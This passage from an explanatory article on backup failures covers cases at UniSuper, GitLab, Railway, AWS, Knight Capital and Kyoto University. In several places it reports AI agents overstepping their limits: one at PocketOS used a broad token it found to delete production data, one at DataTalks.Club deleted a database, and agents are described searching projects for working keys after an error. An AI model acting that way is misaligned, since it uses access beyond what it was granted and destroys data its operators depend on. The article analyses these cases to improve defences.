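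The backups in Google's storage survived because the automatic deletion covered only one private cloud in UniSuper's account. They might not have helped if Google had closed or blocked the whole account, as it blocked Railway's in May 2026. Only the copies with the other provider were outside Google's control.

Restoring everything took 14 days. UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) reports that an independent audit traced the cause to the cloud provider, and that no member data was lost. The joint statement had said only that the backups "minimised data loss", so some non-member data may have been lost.

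About a month after the outage, Australia's financial regulator, APRA, wrote to the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. It didn't mention UniSuper, and said it had seen the same weaknesses at many firms. APRA's *Security and adequacy of backups* (2024) asks firms to isolate their backups enough that a compromise of the live systems doesn't compromise the backups too. It also asks them to ensure that no "single account or person" may modify or delete both.

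The rule about single accounts is easier to check than the one about isolation, but it covers less. In the worked example, the pipeline's key has no permission of its own over the backup account, so the setup would pass a check of single accounts even though the backups are not isolated. The rule also would not have prevented UniSuper's loss, because the deletion did not come from an account UniSuper controlled.

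### Encryption keys

A backup can also become useless even when its data is intact. Cloud providers usually encrypt disks and backups in two layers. A *data key* encrypts the data, and the provider stores an encrypted copy of that key beside the data. A *master key*, held in a separate key service, decrypts the data key. To read a backup, the storage system sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which returns it decrypted.

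If someone deletes the master key, nobody can unlock the data keys, and every copy that depends on them becomes unreadable, wherever it is stored and even if the storage blocks all deletions. Companies sometimes do this on purpose to erase a former customer's data, because deleting one key is quicker than finding every copy. In the worked example, if the company had encrypted all four copies under one master key in its main account, someone with the administrator's key could delete the master key and make all four unreadable, including the disk in the safe.

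The large providers therefore make customers wait before a master key disappears for good.

| Provider | Waiting period | Default | Who sets or shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 7 to 30 days | 30 days | Whoever requests the deletion chooses the length |
| Google Cloud | 24 hours to 120 days for most keys | 30 days | The customer sets the length when creating the key |
| Microsoft Azure | 7 to 90 days | 90 days | Someone with permission to purge keys can end it early, unless the customer has turned on purge protection |

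In all three services, the key stops working when the waiting period begins, but someone with the right permission can still recover it during that period. Applications that can't read their data would normally alert staff within minutes. But AWS servers keep a disk's unlocked data key while the disk is attached, so a server can run normally until someone detaches the disk and tries to reattach it. Staff get even less warning from backups, since most companies go weeks without reading one. A program that chose AWS's minimum wait of seven days could destroy the key before anyone tried to restore a backup.

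AWS also lets customers import their own key material, which they can delete without a waiting period. Data encrypted with it is then lost unless the customer kept a copy of the key material elsewhere to import again.

Encrypting each copy with its own key reduces the danger. AWS's keys ordinarily belong to one region, so an encrypted snapshot copied to another region needs a key there. If the first key is lost, the second copy is still readable. An administrator who can delete keys in both regions can still make both copies unreadable.

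### Why broad, long-lived tokens are common

The token that the AI agent found at PocketOS gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Abdelwahab says Railway also offers narrower tokens, which cover one workspace or one project, down to a single environment within it. A fourth method, meant for outside applications, grants only the permissions that the user approves. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave a token too much access.

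A token limited to the production project could probably still have been used to delete the production volume. Account, workspace and project tokens work in different places, but he doesn't indicate that they allow different actions there.

Someone setting up a job often doesn't know exactly which permissions it will need, so a broad token is the easier choice. A token with too few permissions makes the job fail at once with an error, while one with too many lets the job run and may never cause any harm. A security specialist whom Hummer (2017) interviewed after NotPetya called excess access one of the most common weaknesses, and said organisations grant it for simplicity, so that a change in someone's needs won't slow the business down.

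People choose long-lived tokens for a similar reason. A token that expires will eventually stop a nightly job, so they pick one that doesn't. Years later, they are afraid to delete it because they don't know what else uses it.

A script won't use a forgotten token in a file it never opens. If the provider rejects the script's own key, the script prints an error and stops, unless its author programmed it to try something else. An AI agent that gets the same error may well search the project for a key that works, as many engineers would. The agent also often runs under a developer's login on the developer's machine, where it can open any file the developer can.

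In the notation above, an ordinary script stays within D(c), what its own credential can do directly, while an agent may use anything in R(c). The PocketOS case shows that this can happen, but a single case is little evidence of how often it does. NotPetya, a fixed program, also used credentials it found, but its makers had to write that step into it, whereas an agent can take the step without anyone having programmed it.

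### Is this just access management?

These problems are not new. The usual advice is to give each user and program only the permissions it needs, make credentials expire and keep backups under another account. Following it would have prevented much of the damage at Code Spaces and Maersk, where no AI was involved. APRA's *Additional insights on common cyber resilience weaknesses* lists the management of privileged access among the problems APRA keeps finding at financial firms, so the advice is evidently hard to follow even for regulated organisations.

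In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security called the PocketOS incident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy", while Aaron Rose of Check Point argued that an agent is "a new kind of identity". Both men work for security companies. They disagree less than they seem to, because Rose wants each agent to have its own account, minimal permissions, an audit trail and a record of its normal behaviour, which is mostly what a careful administrator would want for any program.

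The objection is right about the remedies, but access reviews usually check accounts one at a time, to see whether each account's permissions suit its job. Every account can pass while a chain of stored keys still leads from a test server to the backups, or while all the copies depend on one master key. Such reviews also miss causes outside the customer's permissions, as in UniSuper's loss.

Agents also make unneeded permissions riskier. Companies have tolerated these permissions for years, partly because most programs never use them. An agent looking for a way to finish its task might use them, so a token that sat harmlessly in a file can become dangerous once someone starts an agent in that folder.

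## Backups that had stopped working before they were needed

Like a forgotten token, a fault in a backup can go unnoticed for years before it does any harm. Engineers call this a *dormant fault*, meaning one that has no visible effect until someone needs the faulty component. Staff hear about a fault in a live database almost at once because people use it all day, but hardly anyone reads a backup until the original is gone. If a nightly backup job breaks in March and someone deletes the database in November, the newest copy is eight months old, if any copy is left.

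### How one fault stops several backups

The small company in the earlier example kept nightly dumps in a second cloud account and copied one to a disk in a safe each month. Suppose a database upgrade makes the dump program fail. The dumps stop that night, and at the end of the month there is no new dump to copy to the disk. The upgrade has stopped both backups, although they are in different places and nobody has touched either.

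Companies often send the error messages from all their scheduled jobs through one mail server or chat channel. If messages stop getting through, all of those jobs can fail unnoticed, and a fault that someone would have fixed the next morning can last for months.

Untested assumptions can also leave data without a working backup. The people who manage the disks may not take snapshots because the database team makes dumps, while the database team never tries loading a dump because it assumes snapshots exist. Each decision would be reasonable if the assumption about the other team were correct.

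### GitLab, 31 January 2017

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives an unusually frank account of how the company lost part of its main database. At the time, its public service, GitLab.com, had one main database server and one replica.

At about 17:20 UTC that Tuesday, an engineer copied the production database into the staging environment to test a way of spreading queries over several servers. Staging normally got a fresh copy at 01:00 each night, but the engineer wanted newer data.

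The load on the database rose sharply from about 19:00. Spam was probably one cause. Another was a background job to remove a GitLab employee's account and all its data, after a troll had reported the employee for abuse.

By about 23:00 the replica had fallen so far behind that the main server had already discarded parts of the log the replica still needed. GitLab kept no archive of the log, so the engineers had to empty the replica's data directory and copy the whole database again. The copying program hung with no indication of why. While trying to fix this, they changed a setting on the main server. Postgres then failed to restart because a different setting was far too high, though that value had caused no trouble for almost a year.

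At about 23:30 one engineer suspected that leftover files were blocking the copy and deleted the data directory again, but on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within seconds. By then only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes remained. (The copying program had been waiting for the main server to start sending data, which is normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention it.)

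The engineers then went looking for a backup.

| Protection | State that night | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | Empty | Engineers had wiped it in order to rebuild it |
| Nightly `pg_dump` files in Amazon's S3 storage | None there | The job used the wrong version of the program and stopped with an error |
| Emails about failed jobs | Sent but not delivered | The receiving mail server rejected them |
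| Disk snapshots in Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Not switched on for the database servers | Staff assumed the other backups were enough |
| Logical-volume (LVM) snapshots, which Linux makes of its own disks | Working, with one copy almost a day old and one six hours old | GitLab made them to supply the staging environment |

The dumps failed because GitLab's software package ran the wrong version of `pg_dump`. The package included the Postgres tools in versions 9.2 and 9.6, and chose between them by checking a file in the local database directory. The dump job ran on an application server, which had no database directory, so the package defaulted to 9.2. The database ran 9.6, and `pg_dump` stops with an error when the major versions differ. Presumably the job had worked until GitLab upgraded the database.

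GitLab also deleted dumps automatically once they reached a certain age. This cleanup seems to have continued after new dumps stopped arriving, until the storage was empty. If the cleanup job had always kept the last good dump, the engineers would have had at least an old backup to restore.

The dump job reported errors only by email, and the mail server rejected those emails because GitLab hadn't set up DMARC for mail from its scheduled jobs. DMARC is a standard for checking that an email comes from the domain it names.

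### Why these were not five independent failures

People often describe the incident as five backup methods failing independently. The number comes from the summary GitLab (2017) published the next day, while the recovery was still going on. GitLab wrote that of five backup and replication techniques, "none are working reliably or set up in the first place".

GitLab's postmortem lists only four backup methods. The earlier summary probably counted one of them twice, because the engineers' notes list the regular backups and the backups to S3 separately, though both were the same nightly dump. The LVM snapshots worked as intended, and GitLab used one to recover, although it had not designed them for disaster recovery.

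The other three were not independent. A healthy replica would have saved nearly everything, because the Postgres log records changes to tables, not the deletion of files from the main server's disk. But the replica was empty because of the same trouble that led the engineer to delete files. GitLab was therefore most likely to lose the main copy when the replica was already down.

The Azure snapshots were off because staff trusted the other backups and because restoring a snapshot could take days, and had once taken more than a week. Staff had no reason to stop trusting the dumps, since the emails reporting their failure were rejected. The version mismatch and the email fault seem to have had separate causes, though the email fault hid the mismatch. GitLab says the backups went untested because no one was responsible for checking that they could be restored.

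### The six-hour-old copy

GitLab restored the copy that the engineer had made at 17:20 for the unrelated test. Without it, the newest copy would have dated from the previous night, and GitLab would have lost almost a day of data instead of about six hours.

The recovery was slow because nobody had planned to restore production from staging. GitLab ran staging on slow disks to save money, so copying the data back took around 18 hours. The staging copy also lacked webhooks, the settings that notify other programs when something happens in a project. GitLab removes them from staging so that tests don't set off real notifications. The engineers recovered the webhooks by loading the original snapshot into a second database. The service was fully back at about 18:00 on 1 February.

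Everything users had added to the database after 17:20 was gone. GitLab estimates the loss affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The code survived in separate storage, and GitLab used it to recreate the lost projects in a basic form, without their issues or proposed code changes.

GitLab then started making LVM snapshots every hour and put the age of its newest dump on a public dashboard. When the postmortem came out, the newest dump was three days old because GitLab had paused dumps while it rebuilt its replicas. That was a long gap, but this time it was publicly visible. Displaying the age of the last good copy also catches failures that an error email can't, because the age keeps rising if a job never starts or its emails disappear.

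### The lost season of The Challenge Sverige

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, because the finished edit had disappeared from a server at the production company Mastiff. Accounts conflict on who or what deleted it.

The newspaper Aftonbladet broke the story on 14 October, citing unnamed sources. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the sources said that Mastiff had let an AI agent into the server and that the agent had deleted the whole project beyond recovery, wiping out many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a "tekniskt haveri" (technical breakdown) but said it didn't know about any AI agent.

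TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then told Aftonbladet that the cause was not an "AI agent that acted independently" but the "human factor". Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, points out that this does not rule out AI. Her description would also fit someone who used an AI tool carelessly. The denial was broader by 19 October, when Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that a TV4 investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

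TV4's account is better supported because it comes from a named executive and follows an investigation, although TV4 commissioned the show and the server belonged to Mastiff. The claim about an agent comes from anonymous sources and gives few details. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* noted that there were no reports of what the agent was doing on the server. On this evidence, the case shouldn't count as data loss caused by an AI agent.

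The backup failure is much less disputed. Lindqvist said "the big problem" was that Mastiff's backup hadn't worked, and Aftonbladet's sources also said that the edit was unrecoverable. Lindqvist didn't explain the failure in the remarks that Landymore quotes. The backup may have stopped weeks earlier, as happened at GitLab, or the same mistake may have destroyed both copies.

The raw footage survived, so editors can recut the season from scratch. This takes months of labour, whereas restoring a working backup might have taken hours or days. TV4 had planned to show the season from 22 November and moved it to 2027.

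### How long a fault stays hidden

Emergency equipment, such as standby pumps and shutdown valves, has the same problem because it sits idle until it is needed. Engineers use a short formula to estimate how much of the time it is broken without anyone knowing, and the formula applies equally well to backups.

If silent faults develop at a rate of λ per year, and staff test the backup every T years and repair whatever they find, the backup is broken for a fraction of about λ × T/2 of the time. This is because a fault can start at any point between two tests, so it lasts T/2 on average before a test reveals it. PTC's *Lambda-Tau Calculations*, a help page for reliability software, gives the same formula for this fraction, which is called the *average unavailability*.

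If a backup develops one silent fault every two years, λ is 0.5 per year. With yearly tests, the formula gives 0.5 × 1 / 2, or 25%. With weekly tests, T is 1/52 of a year and the result is 0.48%.

The formula is an approximation for small λT. If faults arise at random at a constant rate, the exact value is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT), the simplest case of a formula in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010).

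| Time between tests | λT | Approximation, λT/2 | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 2 | 100% | 57% |
| One year | 0.5 | 25% | 21% |
| One month | 0.042 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| One week | 0.0096 | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| One day | 0.0014 | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The approximation is always too high because it also counts new faults in a backup that is already broken. The relative error is roughly λT/3, so the estimate is about 3% too high when λT is 0.1 and 17% too high for the yearly test. The approximation is useless for a test every four years. By the exact calculation, a company that tests yearly has no working backup for about 78 days a year on average. Weekly tests reduce that to less than two days.

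Yearly tests are fine for much more reliable equipment. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a safety component that fails about once in 57 years. On average it passes about 56 yearly tests before it fails one, and the fraction of time it spends broken but undetected (λT/2) is below 1%. A backup job depends on passwords, software versions and free disk space, which all change far more often than a valve does. One fault every two years is only an illustration, but it seems more realistic for a backup than one every 57.

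MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes include the time spent on tests and repairs in the total time without a working backup. If each repair takes two days, one fault every two years adds an average of one day a year. Switching from weekly to daily tests would cut the time faults go unnoticed from under two days a year to about six hours, but repairs would still take a day a year. Daily tests therefore achieve little if nobody acts on the results until the following week.

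The formula also treats the loss of the original as unrelated to the state of the backup. That is reasonable for GitLab's dumps, which were already failing before the trouble began, but it would have been badly wrong for the replica, which was down because of the same problem that led to the deletion. Faults don't occur at a constant rate either. Many follow an upgrade or a changed password, so it makes sense to run an extra test after each one.

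### Grigorev's nightly restore

A backup program can finish and log "backup completed" even when nobody can load the result. Restoring the backup is the way to check, and Alexey Grigorev automated that test after an AI agent deleted the DataTalks.Club database.

alexeyondata describes a routine that runs every night on AWS:

1. At 02:00 AWS makes its usual automated backup.
2. At about 03:00 a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
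3. A second program runs a query on the new database that counts the rows in the `email` table.
4. If the query works, the routine stops the new database without deleting it, so Grigorev pays for its storage but not for computing time.
5. The routine then deletes the database it restored the night before.

A successful test restore shows that the backup exists, that the restore has the permissions and encryption keys it needs, and that the database starts and answers queries. It also measures part of the recovery time. GitLab would have learned from such a test that its dumps were missing, and a timed restore from staging would have revealed the 18-hour wait.

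The order of the steps also matters. Grigorev says the routine deletes yesterday's restored database only after today's has passed the check, so a run of failed backups would leave him with the last good copy. GitLab's cleanup, by contrast, kept deleting old dumps when there were no new ones to replace them.

Grigorev can also start the restored database and switch users to it if the live one fails, though its data would be up to a day old.

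### What a restore test misses

Grigorev's query would succeed on an empty table, because zero is a valid count. When the Railway customer found the users and courses tables empty, backups of those empty tables could have been passing this test every night. A better test would compare each important table's row count with the previous night's and raise an alarm after a sharp fall. It would also check the date of the newest record, to catch a job that keeps restoring the same old copy. Neither check would detect a script that had set every price to zero, because that requires a query that checks the prices.

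Safety engineers call the share of faults that a test can find its *proof test coverage*. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) classes the rest as failures "only detected by real demands", which for a backup means an actual loss of data. Suppose a weekly test covers 80% of the faults in the earlier example. The other 20% arise at a rate of 0.1 per year. Three years after the last complete check, the chance that at least one is present is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, however often the partial test runs.

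Some defects are there from the start, such as a table left out of the dump. MIT OpenCourseWare uses a separate term, Q₀, for defects that the test doesn't examine, so total unavailability is Q₀ + (1 − Q₀) × λT/2. If Q₀ is 5%, unavailability is about 5.5% with weekly tests and 5.1% with daily tests. The company would then gain far more from checking more tables than from testing more often.

The test also runs under favourable conditions, because Grigorev's programs work inside a functioning AWS account that already has the right permissions and network. After a real loss, staff may have to restore into a new account, find the keys and rebuild the servers that use the database. An occasional restore by someone who has only the written instructions and the backup would test these steps.

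Restore tests, however frequent, cannot show that a copy will survive the event that destroys the original, because the copy can work until that moment. On the day of the DataTalks.Club loss, a test at 03:00 would probably have passed, and `terraform destroy` would still have deleted the snapshot 20 hours later.

The database left over from the test might have survived that command, since Terraform would not have been managing it. But an agent with permission to delete databases in the account could delete it directly.

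The nightly routine is itself an automated actor with permission to delete a database. If a mistake in step five made it target the live database instead of yesterday's copy, the backup test would destroy the live data unless deletion protection blocked the request.

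## Recovery tools that fail with the system or add to the damage

Even a backup that has passed every restore test is useless while the account, login or network needed to restore it is down. Most cloud restores go through the provider's *control plane*, the interface and services customers use to create, change and delete resources. When it is down, customers can't start those restores.

### Railway, 19 May 2026

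Less than four weeks after the PocketOS deletion, Railway lost its control plane when an automated process at Google Cloud suspended the account where Railway ran its dashboard, its API and its own database. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in Railway's *Incident Report* that the suspension was a mistake that also affected many other Google accounts, and that Google did not contact customers beforehand.

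Railway also ran customers' applications on its own hardware and on AWS, and the suspension didn't stop those. But visitors reach them through Railway's *edge proxies*, machines around the world that use a routing table to find the server running each application. The proxies got this table from the control plane and kept temporary copies. Once the copies expired, the proxies couldn't fetch new ones, and every application on Railway became unreachable, including those still running.

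The published times aren't quite consistent. Khanduri and De Arkland say the suspension happened at 22:20 UTC, but Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10. They also say that the cached routes began to expire at 22:35, but that the network worked for an hour without the control plane.

Google restored access to the account at 22:29, about 20 minutes after the first failures. Nearly everything in it was still switched off, and it came back in stages:

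1. The first disk came back at 23:09 and the last at 23:54.
2. The disks were then ready, but Railway had to wait for Google's network, which returned at about 01:30.
3. Railway's system for building and starting applications was back at 01:57. Staff paused new deployments so that the backlog would not overwhelm it.
4. At 02:47 GitHub, which Railway uses for logins and for fetching customers' code, began limiting Railway's requests. The outage had emptied Railway's caches, so it was sending far more requests than usual.
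5. Users could open the dashboard again at 02:55, and Railway confirmed at 04:00 that the API was working.

The dashboard was out for nearly five hours because of a suspension that lasted perhaps twenty minutes. Railway counts the outage as about eight hours.

Customers could not retrieve their database backups during that time, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*. InfoQ names no customer who tried, and its wording closely matches that of a blog post by Northflank, a competitor of Railway. The claim is still plausible, because Railway's instructions for restoring a volume backup start in the dashboard. Customers can restore such a backup only in the same project and environment, so they could not have used it to start again at another provider. Someone with a recent `pg_dump` file outside Railway could have done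 that the same evening.

Some databases still wouldn't start after the dashboard came back. In the discussion under Railway's *GCP Suspension Outage* (2026), several customers reported that Postgres crashed with an error about a missing file. Redeploying the database fixed this for many of them, and at least two confirmed that they had lost no data. It didn't work for a customer called nightystorm, who blamed the Postgres package that Railway downloads at each deployment. Nightystorm said that someone had republished the package in a broken state the day before, and that choosing a slightly older version solved the problem. Other customers found that their version of MongoDB, another database, wouldn't run on the newer Linux kernel. In both cases the data was on the disk, but the owner needed the right version of the program to open it.

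Railway kept its database at Google to avoid a circular dependency, according to a commenter writing as Railway staff in aarondf's Hacker News thread *Incident Report* (2026). If the database had run on Railway, a failure there could have disabled the tools for repairing it. Moving the database out removed that danger but made every customer's application depend on one Google account. Railway had spread the control plane over several Google zones and tested it against the loss of machines, but neither precaution helped when the whole account stopped. UniSuper's two zones had the same weakness.

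Railway admits it did not expect automated enforcement to remove its account. Its network team was already partway through giving each region an independent routing table. The company now plans to spread its database over AWS and its own hardware as well, and to use Google only as a fallback.

### When operators lose their own tools

Railway's customers depended on Railway's control plane. Engineers who run a large network also depend on tools that can fail when the network does.

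During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, a Facebook engineer ran a command to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command cut every connection in the backbone. Facebook's tool for checking such commands and blocking dangerous ones failed to block this one because of a bug, according to Facebook (2021).

An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate its domain names into network addresses, sit in small facilities around the world. Each facility withdraws its servers from the internet if it can't reach the data centres, since this normally means its own connection is faulty. When the backbone went down, every facility did this at once, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

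Facebook's engineers could not get into the data centres over the normal network or the *out-of-band* network, a separate connection meant for emergencies. Many of their diagnostic tools also needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, which are hard to enter, and the machines inside are hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook considers slower recovery from a rare accident a worthwhile tradeoff for better everyday security. That may be right for Facebook, but a company that makes the same choice should include the delay in its estimated recovery time.

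AWS's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with automation that broke something it could not fix. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use, and software keeps its DNS records up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two Enactors in Northern Virginia got in each other's way:

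1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans in the meantime, and the second Enactor applied the latest.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its old check, replaced that plan with its own outdated one.
4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the outdated plan, which was now the one in use.

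DynamoDB's main address record in the region was then empty. The deletion also stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so AWS staff had to repair the system by hand. AWS runs three Enactors so that DNS updates continue if one fails, but this fault could occur only because two were working on the same record. The clean-up resembles GitLab's routine for old database dumps, since both deleted things by age without checking whether anyone still needed them.

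The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. For a customer who needed to restore something that night, several parts of AWS were unavailable:

- Sign-ins to the web console often failed until 1:25 a.m.
- Customers could not open or read support cases until 2:40 a.m. The support centre had moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account details gave it wrong answers, which locked out legitimate users. AWS had prepared for that system giving no answer, but not for a wrong one.
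- Attempts to start new servers failed or were unreliable until 1:50 p.m., fourteen hours after the outage began.

Servers that were already running stayed healthy, so a company with nothing to restore could have got through the night fairly well, but one that had just lost its servers would have needed new ones. Grigorev got his snapshot back through a support case. Had he needed to open one that night, he would have been unable to for almost three hours.

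The recovery caused most of the long delay for new servers. Once DynamoDB was back, the system that manages AWS's physical machines tried to re-register a huge number of them at once. The registrations timed out before it could finish, and each timeout created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers cut the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Facebook also worried about bringing everything back at once, because a sudden surge in power use could have damaged electrical systems. It had practised for that in "storm" drills, which take a whole data centre or region offline, but had never simulated losing the entire backbone.

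### Listing what a restore depends on

An organisation can find many of these dependencies beforehand by working backwards from the restore:

1. Choose an event, such as the suspension of the main cloud account, and write down everything it would disable.
2. Write out the restore as a series of actions, starting with a person at an ordinary laptop.
3. For each action, list the copy, login, key, network, program, machine and person it needs.
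4. For each item, list what that needs in turn, and continue until nothing new appears.
5. Mark every item that the event would disable, unless there is a substitute that it wouldn't.

The restore can go ahead only if the event disables nothing on the finished list of what the restore needs, except items that have a working substitute. The calculation is similar to the one for a credential's reach, but it traces what a restore needs instead of what a key can open.

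The small company from the earlier example keeps nightly dumps in a second cloud account. Suppose its provider suspends the main account by mistake.

| What the restore needs | Where the company has it | Usable after the suspension? |
|---|---|---|
| Last night's dump | The backup account | Yes |
| The key to the backup account | The main account's secret store | No |
| Email, to reset the backup account's password | A mail service whose DNS records are in the main account | No |
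| A server to load the dump into | The main account | No |
| The settings the application needs to start | The main account | No |
| Written instructions | An internal website in the main account | No |
| Someone who has done it before | Two employees | Yes |

The company has a dump less than a day old but can't access it. It could copy the monthly disk's contents to a new server, but it would still lack the settings and instructions. It can fix these problems cheaply by keeping a login for the backup account, a copy of the settings and printed instructions in the safe with the monthly disk, and by opening an account with another provider where it can rent a server.

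People listing what a recovery depends on tend to leave out whatever has always worked, such as company email and DNS. Staff would find many of these omissions by practicing a restore of the data without touching the main account. The exercise should also include starting the application, as Railway's customers found with Postgres and MongoDB.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Repair work can also do damage. GitLab's engineer deleted the wrong directory while repairing a replica, and the AI agent at DataTalks.Club did its damage while cleaning up duplicates it had helped create. Both repairs began with a deletion. At the American stockbroker Knight Capital, staff removed new software to stop a fault, but this spread the fault.

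The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out the agency's findings about Knight Capital, which settled without admitting or denying most of them. Knight's order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Its servers still held Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when it had filled an order, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.

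In July 2012 Knight prepared its router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. To mark orders for the programme, the developers reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no marker, that had formerly switched on a function called Power Peg. The new code would replace Power Peg, so the flag's old meaning should not have mattered. But a technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers, and no one checked the work.

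On 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for customers' orders that had already been filled. While looking for the cause, Knight uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg, and the flag now switched it on there too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC does not estimate how much of that loss came from the rollback. A backup of Knight's systems could not have reversed the trades, because they were made with other firms.

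Knight had missed an earlier warning. Between 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight had earlier lost nearly $7.5 million because of a recovery test. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster recovery exercise using test data, and when trading began on Monday, one desk was still using that data to generate its automatic price quotes. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. A test restore should end with someone confirming that the live system is using live data again.

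### Kyoto University, December 2021

Kyoto University's supercomputer regularly backed up users' files from one storage area, `/LARGE0`, to another, `/LARGE1`. Between 17:32 on 14 December and 12:43 on 16 December 2021, the backup program deleted about 34 million files, some 77 terabytes, from `/LARGE0`, according to the university's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021). Fourteen research groups lost files, and the university could not restore the files of four groups from backup.

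Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, took full responsibility in a letter that The Stack, a technology news site, quotes in machine translation. The backup script included a command to delete its log files that were more than ten days old. HPE improved the script and renamed a variable in that command to make it easier to read. It then released the new version by overwriting the script's file while the old version was still running.

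Changing a bash script while it is running is dangerous because bash reads the script piece by piece as it goes. Halfway through the run, bash began reading the new text. The delete command used the new variable name, but bash had not run the line that set it, so the variable was empty. The command no longer pointed to the log folder and deleted old research files instead.

The university's dates fit this explanation well. The lost files were those that nobody had changed since 17:32 on 3 December, exactly eleven days before the deletion began. The usual `find` test for files older than ten days selects only those at least eleven days old, because `find` rounds ages down to whole days.

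The Stack describes `/LARGE0` as backup storage, but Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* shows that it held the originals. The notice also suggests why some files could not be recovered. Each time the program synchronised the backup with the original, it removed from the backup any file that had disappeared from the original. If a synchronisation ran after the deletion began, it would have removed the backup copies of files already lost. Alternatively, some of the four groups may never have turned backups on, since groups could change their own backup settings.

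A backup program needs to read the originals but not to delete them. Kyoto University replaced the faulty part with a method that involves no deletion. It also began keeping backup copies for about a week after the originals disappear, and told users that they might need to copy important files to another system themselves. A week is short for research data, because a group may not open an old file for months.

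### Why a rollback can fail after the data changes

Knight's rollback failed because the old program and the incoming orders gave the same flag different meanings. A rollback can fail the same way with a database, whose *schema* defines its tables and columns and what each holds.

Suppose an online shop stores prices in dollars, in a column called `price`. A new release stores them in cents in the same column, and converts all the existing prices when staff install it. An item that cost 20 dollars now has the value 2000. An hour later, staff find a bug in the release and roll it back. The old program reads 2000 and charges the customer 2,000 dollars. The rollback tool reports success because it restored the old program, but it left the prices in cents.

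If the new release had deleted the `price` column and put the cents in another one, the old program would have stopped with an error. That is inconvenient but much safer than a wrong price. Restoring a database backup from before the release would make the old program work again, but it would erase every order placed since then.

Two-stage deployment avoids the choice. In the first stage, staff install a release that can handle the new format while the old one stays in use. They start relying on the new format only after every server has that release. For the shop, this takes a new column, `price_cents`, and three new releases:

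| Release | Reads prices from | Writes prices to | Can staff go back one release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | `price` | `price` | |
| 2 (first stage) | `price` | Both columns | Yes, because release 1 ignores the new column |
| 3 (second stage) | `price_cents` | Both columns | Yes, because `price` is still up to date |
| 4 (clean-up) | `price_cents` | `price_cents` | Yes, until someone deletes `price` |

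Between releases 2 and 3, staff fill in `price_cents` for all the older items. If they roll back from release 2 to release 1, they must do this again later, because release 1 changes prices without updating the new column. They also can't safely roll back from release 4 to release 2, because release 2 reads prices from the old column, which hasn't been updated since release 4 took over.

This method also helps when nobody rolls anything back. Deployment pipelines often replace servers a few at a time, so the old and new releases share a database for a while. Knight also installed its code on a few servers each day. It could have avoided the disaster by confirming that Power Peg was gone from all eight servers before accepting orders with the reused flag. A new flag would have been safer still, provided the old code ignored flags it didn't recognise.

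The first stage also has risks. In December 2025 Railway added a column to a table with about a billion rows. The column could stay empty, which normally makes this one of the safest schema changes. Dunnagan and Chen (2025) explain in *Incident Report* that a slow query had locked the table, so the change had to wait, and other requests piled up until the database ran out of connections. For about eight minutes customers could not log in or use the dashboard, the command-line tool or the API. Their applications kept running, but anyone who needed to restore a volume backup would have had to wait.

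Two-stage deployment keeps the old program usable, but it doesn't repair data a faulty release has already written. If release 3 gives every item the wrong price, it writes those prices to both columns, and release 2 will read them. Staff then have to recover the correct prices from an earlier copy of the database. Deleting the `price` column too early is easier to fix, because staff can recreate it and fill it from `price_cents`. Until they do, release 3 can't save any prices, so it makes sense to wait a few weeks before deleting it.

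## Calculating the chance that data and backups are lost together

Suppose a company keeps three backups of its database, and each is unusable 5% of the time. By the λT/2 formula, a backup does about that well if it develops one silent fault every two years and staff test it every ten weeks. The company wants to know the chance that all three are unusable on the day it needs one. The obvious calculation is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. (These figures are illustrative, as are the inputs to all the worked examples that follow.)

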